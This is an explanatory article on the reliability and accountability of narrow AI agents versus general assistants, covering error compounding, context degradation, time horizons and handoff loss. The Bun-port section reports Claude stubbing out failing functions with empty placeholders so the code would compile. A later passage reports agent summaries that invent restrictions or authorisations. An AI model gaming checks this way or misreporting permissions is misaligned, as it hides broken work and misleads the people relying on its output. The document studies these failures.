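# Narrow Task-Scoped Agents and General AI Assistants: Reliability and Accountability in Complex Projects

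## Bounded agents, general assistants and measures of reliability

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. Given a task, it calls a tool, such as a document search, uses the result to choose its next step, and repeats until it finishes or reaches a limit. A firm can give a large professional job to one general-purpose model in a single running session, an arrangement called a general assistant below. Or it can split the job among bounded agents, each with one defined task and only the documents, tools and permissions that task needs. The choice affects how often the finished work contains a mistake, and how easily anyone can later find out where the mistake arose and who has to answer for it.

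Most bounded agents run on the same general models as the assistants they compete with, so the comparison is mainly between ways of organising work and only sometimes between kinds of AI.

### One submittal, checked in two ways

Before a supplier makes a building product, it sends the contractor a submittal, which contains the product data, shop drawings and certificates that show what it intends to deliver. The contractor checks the submittal against the project's drawings and specifications, notes any deviations and forwards it to the architect or engineer. Suppose a hospital project needs forty fire doors. The specification sets the general requirements, a door schedule on the drawings gives the size and fire rating of each door, and a late addendum raises the rating of six doors beside one staircase from 60 to 90 minutes.

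A general assistant would load all of these documents into its context, the text a model can use at each step. (Developers measure context in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) It would then check the doors and list the deviations. The addendum stays in the context throughout, but the model must also attend to everything else in the session.

When three bounded agents do the work, the first turns the specification and the addendum into a list of requirements. The second does the same for the door schedule. The third receives both lists and the submittal, and writes up the deviations. An orchestrator, which may be another agent or an ordinary program, starts each agent and passes the results along. Each transfer is called a handoff, and together the agents form a multi-agent system. Each agent has less to read, and a person can check the two lists before the comparison starts. But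 the third agent never sees the addendum, so if the first agent's list leaves out the change, the third will miss six wrong doors even though it does its own task correctly.

### What "narrow" can mean

People who recommend narrow agents may mean agents with a small task, few permissions, or specialised tools or training. A small task, such as listing fire ratings, limits what the agent has to do. Few permissions limit the damage it can do. An agent that can only read files may misread a drawing, but it cannot send the supplier an approval. Specialised tools or training, such as training a model only on door schedules, affect how well the agent does the task.

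Products combine these limits in different ways. In Claude Code, a coding tool, Anthropic gives each subagent its own context, instructions, tools and permissions. The built-in Explore subagent can search and read code but not change it. Its task and permissions are narrow, but it runs on a general model, either the main session's or another of Anthropic's. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, instead trained a model called SWE-check specifically to find bugs. On Cognition's internal tests, SWE-check matched Claude Opus 4.6, a general model, and ran about ten times faster.

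Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, separate the model from its harness (the software that gives it tools, files and a loop in which to act) and from the environment where its actions take effect. Each can change without the others; a weak model, for instance, can hold broad credentials. They also suggest that a narrow coding agent whose work comes with tests and a record of changes may be easier to verify than a stronger general model that operates an account by reading the screen. That advantage comes from the tests and the record, which a firm could also give to a general assistant.

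### The five arrangements that experiments compare

Experiments often change several of these things at once. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* that earlier comparisons gave the competing systems different prompts, tools or amounts of computation, so nobody could tell which difference had produced the result. In their own experiments, they hold all three constant and vary how the agents communicate. They define five arrangements. In the table, *k* is the maximum number of steps per agent and *n* is the number of agents.

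| Arrangement | Who exchanges messages | How the result comes together | Model calls, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | No one; one agent does everything | The agent writes it | *k* |
| Independent | Each agent reports to an aggregator | The aggregator joins the outputs without comparing them | *n* × *k* |
| Centralised | The orchestrator and each agent | The orchestrator assigns, reviews and combines work over *r* rounds | *r* × *n* × *k* |
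| Decentralised | Every agent and every other agent | The agents debate for *d* rounds and settle on a consensus | *d* × *n* × *k* |
| Hybrid | The orchestrator and each agent, and some agents with each other | The orchestrator combines work after limited exchange among the agents | *r* × *n* × *k*, plus the exchanges |

An agent that reviews its own work still counts as a single agent, because all the reasoning happens in one loop. If three independent agents each checked the forty doors, the aggregator would combine their three lists without resolving any contradictions. Decentralised agents would see one another's lists and debate the differences.

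The last column shows why comparisons need to control for computation. With ten steps per agent, three agents and two rounds, a single agent makes about 10 model calls and a centralised team about 60. If the team does better, the extra calls may be the reason, a doubt that Zhu and Cai also raise about published gains. Kim and colleagues therefore matched the total number of steps, so each member of a team got fewer than an agent working alone. Under this constraint, dividing the work led to results ranging from a large gain to a large loss, depending on the kind of task.

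The three-agent door check is closest to the centralised arrangement in the table, but it is not an exact match. Its program runs the three agents in a fixed order, with no central agent to make judgements, and nothing in it would question an odd requirements list. Many firms run fixed systems like this, so applying the results for the five arrangements to them requires some care.

### Reliability and average accuracy

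Average accuracy measures how often a system is right across many tasks, but a contractor who wants to stop rechecking the output needs to know whether the system will be right every time. Engineers similarly define reliability as the probability that a system runs without failure for a given period in a given environment.

Suppose the contractor runs the door check six times and gets the right list five times. The single-attempt score, which researchers write as pass@1, is five sixths, or 83%. A second measure, pass@4, gives the chance that at least one of four attempts drawn from the six is right. Here it is 100%, since only one attempt went wrong. The measure pass^4 gives the chance that all four are right, and it is only 33%: there are 15 ways to draw four attempts from six, and 5 of them avoid the bad one. In general, for *c* correct attempts out of *n*,

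pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. Yao and colleagues introduced the measure in 2024 with τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. As *k* grows, pass@k can only rise or stay level and pass^k can only fall or stay level, so a developer can describe the same system as near perfect or as unreliable by choosing between them.

The score for a single attempt also depends on how partly correct work is counted. A check that gets 39 of the 40 doors right scores 97.5% with partial credit but zero under a strict pass rate, which counts only outputs that meet every criterion. If a system got each door right 97.5% of the time and its errors were independent, it would produce a fully correct list in about 36% of attempts. Partial credit suits a research memo that an expert will rework anyway. For fire doors, the strict rate is closer to what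 the contractor needs, since one wrong door is a defect regardless of the other 39.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured how far apart these scores are for current models. The Google team wrote 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and grouped them into 136 families of four close variants. Eighteen models answered each question six times, without tools. The five best were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt. The team also used a consistency measure, which required four correct attempts on each of the four variants, or sixteen correct answers in all. On that measure, the same five models averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Small differences between models also widened, with Claude Opus 5.5 trailing GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single attempts and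 by 29.4 on the consistency measure.

If errors had fallen at random, a model with 97% accuracy would have given sixteen correct answers only about 60% of the time. The top models did much better because their errors cluster on particular questions. Across all the models, Kelly and colleagues traced roughly half of the shortfall to questions that a model got wrong on all six attempts, and half to questions that it got wrong on only some attempts. A contractor who runs a check twice will therefore catch errors where the two answers differ, but not a symbol that the model misreads the same way each time.

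These scores do not estimate error rates in ordinary work, because the team kept only questions that at least one model in a trial panel had failed. Individual human testers got 90.8% of the original questions right. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and the two largest causes were misjudging a position, direction or path in an image and miscounting objects. These kinds of error may carry over to ordinary work better than the rates do, since reading a construction drawing consists largely of such judgements.

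### The case for each side

The argument for bounded AI predates today's agents. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed that advanced AI could take the form of many services, each performing a bounded task with bounded time and resources. Together, these services, which would include developing new services, could cover as wide a range of work as a general agent without any single system pursuing long-term goals of its own. Drexler was mainly concerned with safety and control. His proposal only partially supports present-day bounded agents, because he had in mind a variety of distinct systems, while a firm today often assigns several roles to one general model.

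Anthropic made a more practical case in a June 2025 account of its research tool, which Willison (2025) quotes at length in *Anthropic: How we built our multi-agent research system*. A lead agent plans the research and starts three to five subagents, which search in parallel, each with its own context, and send back condensed findings. On Anthropic's internal test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. When asked for the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, the team divided up the companies and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed to find them.

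That figure comes from the sort of comparison that Kim and colleagues criticise. By Anthropic's averages, an agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many, so the multi-agent system probably used nearly four times as much computation as the single agent. The result shows that Anthropic found a good way to use more computation on broad searches, but not how much of the gain came from dividing the work. Anthropic advised against the design for work in which all the agents need the same context or depend heavily on one another.

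Cognition argued the opposite in the same month, in co-founder Walden Yan's essay *Don't Build Multi-Agents*. Antonelli (2025), in *Context Engineering*, quotes the essay's two principles. The first is that agents should share their full working record, not only individual messages. The second is that "actions carry implicit decisions", and conflicting decisions lead to bad results. Yan's example was a copy of the mobile game Flappy Bird. In Floyd's retelling, in *Your Multi-Agent System Is an Org Chart*, two agents built parts of the game without seeing each other's work, and the parts diverged. Giving both agents the full task description did not fix this. jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025) likens the process to a game of telephone.

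Both companies have since changed their positions. Anthropic published a guide in January 2026 that mainly argues, according to gu-log's (2026) summary, that most people do not need several agents. In a passage reproduced in the Korean blog post *Claude 블로그 되짚어보기 #77*, the guide describes teams that spent months on elaborate multi-agent designs and then got equivalent results by prompting one agent better. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), from April, recommends the simplest pattern that could work and warns that details often disappear after several handoffs through an orchestrator. In October Anthropic told developers when to merge subagents back into the main agent, which can improve quality while reducing cost and delay. Yet in November it described a team of 1,000 agents that reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Unlike door submittals, formal proofs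 can be checked piece by piece by a computer, which makes them unusually well suited to large teams.

Cognition also moved towards a middle position, but from the opposite side. *Devin can now Manage Devins* (2026) introduced a coordinating agent that divides a large job among other Devins, each on its own virtual machine, and resolves conflicts between their results. A month later Cognition (2026) announced a second essay by Yan, *Multi-Agents: What's Actually Working*. Yan argues that a narrower class of designs now works, in which several agents contribute intelligence "while writes stay single-threaded". This means that many agents may search, read and review, but the changes go through a single thread. ZenML's summary of the essay adds that training models to communicate and delegate well remains difficult.

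On this view, the contractor could safely let separate agents read the specification and the door schedule, as long as one agent with access to the sources decides what counts as a deviation. The companies now disagree more about how much work can be divided before decisions start to conflict than about whether to divide it.

### What firms deploy

Firms that had agents in use by 2025 mostly restricted what the agents could do on their own. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 practitioners, conducted between April and November 2025. Its main results are based on the 86 survey responses that described systems in production or pilot use. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams had built structured workflows, in which people set the order of the tasks beforehand. For example, one system that prepares requests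 for insurance approval of medical treatment always looks up the coverage first, then reviews the medical necessity, then identifies risks. The agent is free to act only within each task. Only one team allowed unconstrained exploration, and it did so in a sealed test environment.

In the survey, 68% of the systems ran at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% ran fewer than five. Some teams also limited agents to read-only access, others tested every change in a sandbox first, and one limited its agent to the access rights of the person using it.

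Few of these systems were trained for a narrow task. Fourteen of the 20 teams used off-the-shelf models without further tuning, and 17 relied on closed commercial models. The survey also found that 59% of systems combined several models, though only 22 respondents answered that question. A system with several models does not always have several agents. Some teams, for example, kept an old model running because a newer one broke their workflow.

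The survey shows what cautious builders chose, which is weaker evidence than a test of what works best. Pan and colleagues recruited largely through their own professional networks, and they warn against treating the percentages as fixed rates. Their data also predate the models of 2026, which can work unaided for much longer, so teams may already have loosened their limits on steps. The teams set those limits for reliability, which they ranked as their main difficulty, and 74% of the surveyed systems depended on people to check the output.

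## How errors build up when one agent does a long task

Firms have a simple arithmetical reason to limit the number of steps an agent takes on its own. Suppose a job takes *n* steps, all of them must succeed, and each succeeds with probability *p* regardless of what happened earlier. The chance of completing the job is then

P(success) = p^n.

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right will finish a 100-step job about 37% of the time. If it gets 95% right, it will finish about 0.6% of the time.

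Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find the longest job that an agent can finish with a chosen success rate *s*. The answer is ln(s) / ln(p) steps, which gives these approximate values:

| Accuracy per step | Success over 100 steps | Longest job at 50% success | Longest job at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 14 steps | 4 steps |
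| 99% | 37% | 69 steps | 22 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 steps | 223 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps |

Sinha and colleagues point out that compounding also works in agents' favour, although people usually cite it as a reason to doubt that agents can do long jobs. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks like a small improvement on a test of single steps, but it makes the longest feasible job ten times longer.

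Both readings assume that accuracy stays the same throughout the job and that the agent never corrects a mistake. Real agents break both assumptions, and the two departures have opposite effects on the result.

### Repairing mistakes

Suppose 1% of steps go wrong, but a check catches 90% of these errors and the agent then fixes them. The remaining error rate is 0.1% per step, and the chance of finishing 100 steps without an uncorrected error rises from 37% to 90%. If the check catches only half of the errors, the chance is 61%.

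How much a check helps also depends on whether it misses the same things as the agent. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, express the reduction in the error rate as

e × q × (1 − ρ) × (1 − e_r),

where *e* is the original error rate, *q* is the share of errors the check would catch if it were fully independent, *ρ* is its dependence on the agent that did the work, and *e_r* is the chance that the second attempt also fails. With *q* at 0.9 but *ρ* at 0.8, the 100-step job succeeds only about 44% of the time. An agent rereading its own work may be close to that case. Anchan and Sen cite earlier research in which models that reconsidered the same evidence in the same context tended to repeat their errors. A failed test or a total that doesn't balance gives the agent information it did not have before.

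### Context degradation

Sinha and colleagues also tested whether accuracy stays constant, using a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On every turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet when the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, answered without reasoning first, its chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. Based on its first-turn accuracy, it would have been expected to go much longer without an error.

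Its accuracy might have fallen because the context was longer or because it contained mistakes. To separate these causes, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy on turn 100. Even with no errors in the history, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length alone had some effect. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. For models with more than 200 billion parameters, length had almost no effect over 100 turns, but they still made more mistakes after seeing their own errors. Under these conditions, a mistake does more damage than the formula accounts for, because it also makes the next one more likely.

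Models that reason before answering did not have this second problem. Qwen3 models with reasoning on were about as accurate on turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Today's leading agents run on reasoning models, so their past errors probably lead to fewer new ones than in models without reasoning, at least on tasks this simple. Reasoning also allowed much longer runs. Sinha and colleagues measured how many additions a model could do in one turn while getting the total right at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. By the formula above, GPT-5 was right on about 99.99% of steps and Gemini on about 99.8%.

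When the error rate changes from step to step, the chance of finishing is the product of each step's success rate instead of *p^n*, and even a gradual rise in errors can greatly reduce it. Anchan and Sen describe a hypothetical job in which each step adds 400 tokens to the context. The failure rate starts at about 1% and reaches 5% by the 22nd step and 19% by the 100th. The chance of finishing all 100 steps is about one in 50,000, compared with about 40% if the failure rate had stayed at its starting level. They chose these numbers to be plausible and did not measure them.

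Anchan and Sen's pilot experiment measured the effect of context length in 1,000 calls to gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. The model attempted the same 100 arithmetic word problems twice at each of five context lengths. Anchan and Sen lengthened the context with ordinary prose that contained no digits. An instruction at the top told the model to give its answer on the last line in a fixed format.

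| Tokens in context | Wrong number | Answer line missing | Either fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 107 | 5.5% | 0% | 5.5% |
| 2,117 | 5.0% | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| 8,023 | 5.5% | 5.0% | 10.0% |
| 31,641 | 3.5% | 6.5% | 10.0% |
| 63,129 | 6.0% | 25.5% | 29.5% |

The arithmetic did not get measurably worse, but the model increasingly failed to follow an instruction that was now about 63,000 tokens away. At the longest setting, 51 responses had no answer line, but 47 of them still gave the correct number. A person could use those answers, but a program that looked for the answer line would miss them. Similarly, a model doing the fire-door check might still compare ratings correctly late in a session but stop citing the source page that its instructions require for each deviation. Anchan and Sen predict that repeating the instruction next to the question would largely fix the problem, though they did not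 test this.

The pilot used one small model on a low reasoning setting, and it could have missed a change of about four percentage points in the arithmetic error rate. Irrelevant prose is also easier for a model to handle than a real working record. On a ledger task whose steps depended on earlier entries, the same model did become less accurate as the context grew.

Studies of more realistic work found larger declines. Anchan and Sen cite Laban and colleagues (2025) for a similar decline over conversations with many turns. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on agent failures, describes a 2025 study of web agents that succeeded on 40% to 50% of short tasks. When the researchers placed the same tasks within a longer history, the success rate fell below 10%, even though the necessary information was still in the context. The agents mostly lost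 track of the objective and got stuck in loops. In another 2025 study, coding agents in long conversations reread files and repeated tool calls that had already failed, which cluttered the context further.

### How long a task models can complete

Newer models can nevertheless complete much longer tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures this by a model's "time horizon". According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it times human experts on software tasks, runs each model six times on every task, and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% success rate. It measures the difficulty of the work, and the agent usually takes less time than the person.

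METR put GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached a 50% horizon of about 12 hours by early 2026. Cotra, who works at METR, warns against taking that estimate literally, since its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Few of METR's tasks were long enough to tell the best models apart.

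METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published on 20 November and covers much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The one-week figure is presumably for 50% success. If the ratio between GPT-5's 50% and 80% horizons still held, 40 hours at 50% would correspond to about 7 hours at 80%, but that is a rough guess.

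The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% across different ways of handling uncertainty in how long humans take on the tasks. But a systematic error in those human times, as large as the usual difference between two people, would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

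### The gap between 50% and 80%

GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 5.5 times its 80% horizon. If every minute of work carried the same risk of a fatal mistake, the ratio would be ln(0.5) / ln(0.8), or about 3.1. The larger ratio suggests that compounding risk doesn't fully explain the failures. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Task length is therefore partly a stand-in for difficulty, because some tasks contain a step that the model cannot do at all. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes, and that difficulty rose steadily only for longer tasks.

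A 50% horizon is useful to a firm only if someone can quickly tell good work from bad. Suppose a person would need time *T* for a job, an agent succeeds with probability *p*, and a failed attempt is worthless. Delegation saves staff time if checking the work takes less than *p* × *T*. GPT-5's 50% horizon is 2 hours 17 minutes, so for a job of that length the check must take less than about 69 minutes. If checking the answer means redoing most of the work, delegation saves no staff time.

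Even 80% is low for work that nobody will check. A project made up of ten such jobs, all of which must be right, would succeed only about 11% of the time if their failures were independent. Higher levels of reliability shorten the horizon sharply. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula for the horizon at any success rate *p*:

horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β),

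where *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* describes how steeply success falls with length. GPT-5's two figures imply a *β* of about 0.8, which would put its 99% horizon at roughly half a minute. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and a few faulty ones could distort the result. Half a minute is therefore only an indication of scale.

These hours also do not translate directly into hours of an engineer's or accountant's work. METR's tasks mostly involve software, have clear success criteria and need no background on the project. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the work as a whole. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the November update included some tasks that depend on judgement, and METR staff did not consider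 any of the AI-designed evaluations useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) finds that METR-style estimates at 80% success are 33 and 41 times longer than the horizons OpenAI and Google see in their own work. Naam extrapolated those estimates from a general capability index, so the exact ratios deserve little weight, but a large gap is consistent with METR's warnings.

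### The Bun port

One of the largest jobs that AI agents have completed shows how checks can keep errors from building up. Bun, a program for running JavaScript code, was bought by Anthropic in December 2025. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that this would have taken a small team of engineers a year. The port took 11 days and 6,502 commits, or saved sets of changes. If every commit had needed to be right the first time, a 99.9% success rate per commit would have given the project a 0.15% chance of succeeding.

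None of the first full draft worked. The Rust compiler, which rejects code that breaks the language's rules, listed about 16,000 errors, and the agents worked through them. They then ran Bun's existing test suite, which makes about a million checks. The tests were written in TypeScript, so they could run against the new version without translation. Within two days of the first run on Bun's test servers, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23, and on 14 May the suite passed on all six platforms. Most mistakes could thus be found and repaired, which took time and money but did not end the project. Willison (2026) reports that the computation would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Claude Code has used the Rust version since 17 June.

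The port does not show how far one agent can get in a single session. Sumner ran as many as 64 copies of Claude at once, in groups where one fixed errors, two reviewed the changes and one applied the corrections. Much of the work was translating 1,448 files, many of them separately. METR would not count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, and by the same reasoning, the port is less impressive as a single long task than its size suggests.

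The automatic checks also missed some problems. When Sumner asked for code that compiled, Claude replaced some failing functions with empty placeholders that compiled but did nothing. He fixed this by telling the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. Those agents also caught bugs that the compiler had missed, including one that would have released the same memory twice. Sumner spent about three hours settling the translation rules with Claude, tried them on three files, and then watched the output for most of the 11 days, changing the process whenever it went wrong.

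Few professional documents come with anything like Bun's test suite. In the fire-door check, a program could confirm that the list contains forty doors and that every rating is a permitted value. It would still accept the old 60-minute rating for the six doors beside the staircase, because 60 minutes is a permitted value. A person or another agent has to check the list against the addendum to catch that mistake.

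## What a handoff loses and when dividing the work still pays

A firm can limit context degradation by dividing a long job among several agents. Each agent does a few steps and then passes notes to a fresh agent, so none has to work from a long context. But the fresh agent has only the information in the notes, so it can miss something like the fire-door addendum. Handoff loss is the added chance of failure from information that a handoff drops or distorts. Dividing the work is worthwhile when this loss is smaller than the loss from the longer contexts that division avoids.

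### What notes leave out and what they add

*AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can build and improve AI agents, reports how often handoffs failed in one multi-agent system. An orchestrator gathers the requirements and writes requests to a coding subagent, which sees only those requests and the files in a shared workspace. In 29 of 292 builds (9.9%), the orchestrator knew the name of a required data field but never passed it on. These cases clustered in compliance review, where affected builds scored 0.18 on average and the rest scored 0.44. Harder builds may lose more at handoffs and also score lower for other reasons, so the gap could overstate the effect of these omissions. The 9.9% is a minimum because a detail that reached the subagent only after it had written the code counted as a coding error.

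Agents lose more information when they summarise one another's summaries. In the experiments in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026), agents had to hand over rules they had worked out for themselves, and all six models tested lost some information. Most of the loss came from this repeated summarising and disappeared when each agent wrote its summary from the full record of the work. A firm can therefore avoid much of the loss by keeping that record and having agents summarise from it, though the agents will have more to read.

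Notes can also contain claims that the record does not support. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, examined the summaries that agents write for their successors when their context fills up, using artificial tasks with a known list of permissions. For two open-weight models, 1.2% and 2.4% of the summaries stated a restriction nobody had imposed, and 0.1% and 1.3% stated an authorisation nobody had given. Most of the false restrictions appeared after the agent had reasoned that an action needed approval, and the summary then recorded this guess as a rule. The agents' instructions included the vague sentence "Some actions need approval." When Chu replaced it with one explaining where requirements come from, false restrictions fell from 1.8% to 0.3% of summaries on new tasks. These rates are low, but an agent that reads in its notes that the architect has accepted the 60-minute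 doors has little reason to check.

Longer messages help up to a point. *TeamGym* (2026) is a test environment in which each agent holds part of the information for a joint decision. Raising the limit on each message from 32 to 128 tokens increased the success rate from 55.3% to 78.6%, but a limit of 256 tokens brought no further gain.

### Why one agent should do at least as well

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, argue that passing messages can only lose information. Let *Y* be the right answer, *C* everything that a single agent has in its context, and *M* the messages that a team's agents write from *C*. By a theorem called the data processing inequality,

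I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I(Y; C) measures how much knowing *C* reduces uncertainty about *Y*. The proof that the single agent can do at least as well is simple. It could write the same messages to itself and then make the same decision from them, so its lowest achievable error rate cannot be higher than the team's. A general assistant checking the fire doors could write out the requirements list and compare the doors with that list alone. It would then do as well as the three bounded agents, and it could also look back at the addendum.

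*On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) proves a similar result for any network of agents whose messages never loop back. Unless some agent brings in outside information, the network cannot beat an ideal decision maker who has all the same evidence. The paper also shows that when forecasts of *Y* are scored by log loss, each handoff in a chain raises the loss by exactly the information about *Y* that the earlier message held and the later one lacks. This increase can be zero but never negative, and the increases from successive handoffs add up. A test or a new source can raise the limit on how well the team can do, but a reviewing agent that only rereads the final notes cannot.

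Both proofs concern the best possible use of the available information, but a real model can fail to follow an instruction in its context, as gpt-oss-20b did when it left out the answer line. Tran and Kiela state that their result assumes "perfect context utilization". *PACE* (2026) adds that the total reasoning budget must stay the same, and that the bound need not apply to teams when a job needs separate contexts, parallel tools or isolated environments for running code. Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, prove much the same theorem and treat it as a sanity check. A hierarchy of agents is useful only because some constraint, in their model mainly the size of the context window, makes it impractical to show everything to one agent.

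Tran and Kiela tested their argument on questions that require combining several facts. They compared one agent with five team designs, using four models. Every system had the same limit on thinking tokens, the tokens a model spends on reasoning before it answers. With a limit of 1,000, the single agent averaged 41.8% correct and the teams between 33.3% and 38.8%. With a limit of 10,000, the single agent averaged 42.6%. The three designs in which several agents each worked on the whole question almost matched it, at 42.0% to 42.3%, while the two that split the question into parts averaged 38.7% and 39.9%. With a limit of 100, most teams beat the single agent, but the models barely reasoned at that level.

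Dropped answers explain only some of the difference. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1,000 tokens, the single agent correctly answered 124 questions that a sequential team got wrong, and the reverse happened on 72. In 23 of the 124, the right answer came up in the team's reasoning but was missing from its final response. In the other 101, it never came up. The team considered about twice as many people, places and other entities as the single agent, and Tran and Kiela conclude that it drifted from the question.

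They also tested what happens when the single agent cannot use its context well. They replaced some of the tokens in Qwen3-30B's input with random ones. The single agent was still ahead with 30% of the tokens replaced, but the sequential team was clearly better at 70%. Adding irrelevant sentences on a similar topic narrowed the single agent's lead without reversing it. Project files contain much irrelevant text but few random words, so this is weak support for dividing ordinary work. The questions also needed no tools, and each was short compared with a professional job.

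Ao and colleagues ran a harsher test with 200 four-option multiple-choice questions. GPT-4.1 mini alone got 90.7% right. They then arranged copies of it in a chain where only the first agent saw the question. Accuracy fell to 41.2% with two agents, 43.5% with three and 22.5% with five, which is no better than guessing. This is close to a worst case, because the first agent in the three-agent chain was told to analyse the question without answering it. On a subset of 50 questions, three agents that passed along a probability for each option got 75.2% right, compared with 58.1% for three that passed along prose. But the probability format also let the first agent answer the question, so the improvement did not come only from clearer notes.

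A firm would normally let later agents open the source documents. The October 2026 version of Ao and colleagues' paper allows for this and shows that two notes of the same length can leave very different amounts of work. Suppose a service centre has twelve appointments but staff for only eleven, and outside providers may be able to take one. An agent could report whether one named provider is free. If so, the coordinator can finish the plan immediately. Or the agent could report whether any provider is free. If one is, the coordinator knows that opening the record will solve the problem. Ao and colleagues prove that choosing reports only to finish as many plans as possible immediately can arbitrarily increase the work needed to complete the rest. In the fire-door check, a note that an addendum changes some ratings would be enough if the third agent could open the addendum.

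### Why teams might gain more on longer tasks

Tang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Task Complexity in Evaluating LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, reach an apparently opposite conclusion. They describe a task by its depth *d*, the number of steps in sequence, and its width *w*, the number of different skills that each step needs. If an agent applies each skill correctly with probability *q*, it gets a step right with probability σ = q^w and the whole task right with probability σ^d. In a team, *N* agents attempt each step independently. An aggregator then picks the right answer with probability *r*, provided at least one agent has found it. The team's chance of success is

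[r × (1 − (1 − σ)^N)]^d.

This is the form that their proofs use; as Anchan and Sen point out, one of the printed definitions leaves *r* outside the power.

Suppose one agent gets 90% of steps right, and a team has three such agents and an aggregator that picks correctly 95% of the time. Over 10 steps, the single agent succeeds 35% of the time and the team 59%. Over 50 steps, the single agent succeeds 0.5% of the time and the team 7%. The team is therefore 1.7 times as likely to succeed over 10 steps and 14 times as likely over 50, although its lead in percentage points shrinks. Tang and colleagues prove that the relative gain grows without limit as depth increases, but levels off at (rN)^d − 1 as width increases, where r is the aggregator's accuracy, N is the number of agents and d is the depth.

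The team in the theorem gains by repeating every step. It never divides the job, so no agent hands unfinished work to another and there is no handoff loss. The team also uses several times as much computation as the single agent, whose performance does not decline as its context grows. The gain would be smaller if the agents' mistakes were not independent, as seems likely when they all run on one model. The theorem is therefore compatible with Tran and Kiela's, which holds computation constant, and neither shows how finely a firm should divide a long job.

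The experiments share some of these limits. Tang and colleagues compared a single Qwen-2.5-32B model with debating teams of four to six agents, but did not equalize the computation each used. On 900 mathematics problems, the teams' advantage grew with both depth and width. Depth had the larger effect, though they tested only depths from two to four. On writing tasks of up to 20 sentences, the single agent and the teams usually scored within about 5% of each other on quality. The single agent did worse mainly because it more often broke a constraint, such as the requirement to include a keyword.

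*Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2025) proves that when a team of transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, divides up its reasoning, it can shorten the longest chain of reasoning only by communicating more. If the amount of communication stays fixed however long the input gets, a single agent could also do the task in a fixed number of steps.

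### A model that counts both costs

Anchan and Sen put context degradation and handoff loss into the same model. They measure the risk at each step by its log-loss,

g = −ln(1 − ε),

where ε is the chance that the step fails. For small risks the two numbers are almost equal, so a 1% chance of failure gives a log-loss of about 0.01. The advantage of log-loss is that it adds up across steps. If the total is *G*, the chance of finishing without a failure is e^(−G).

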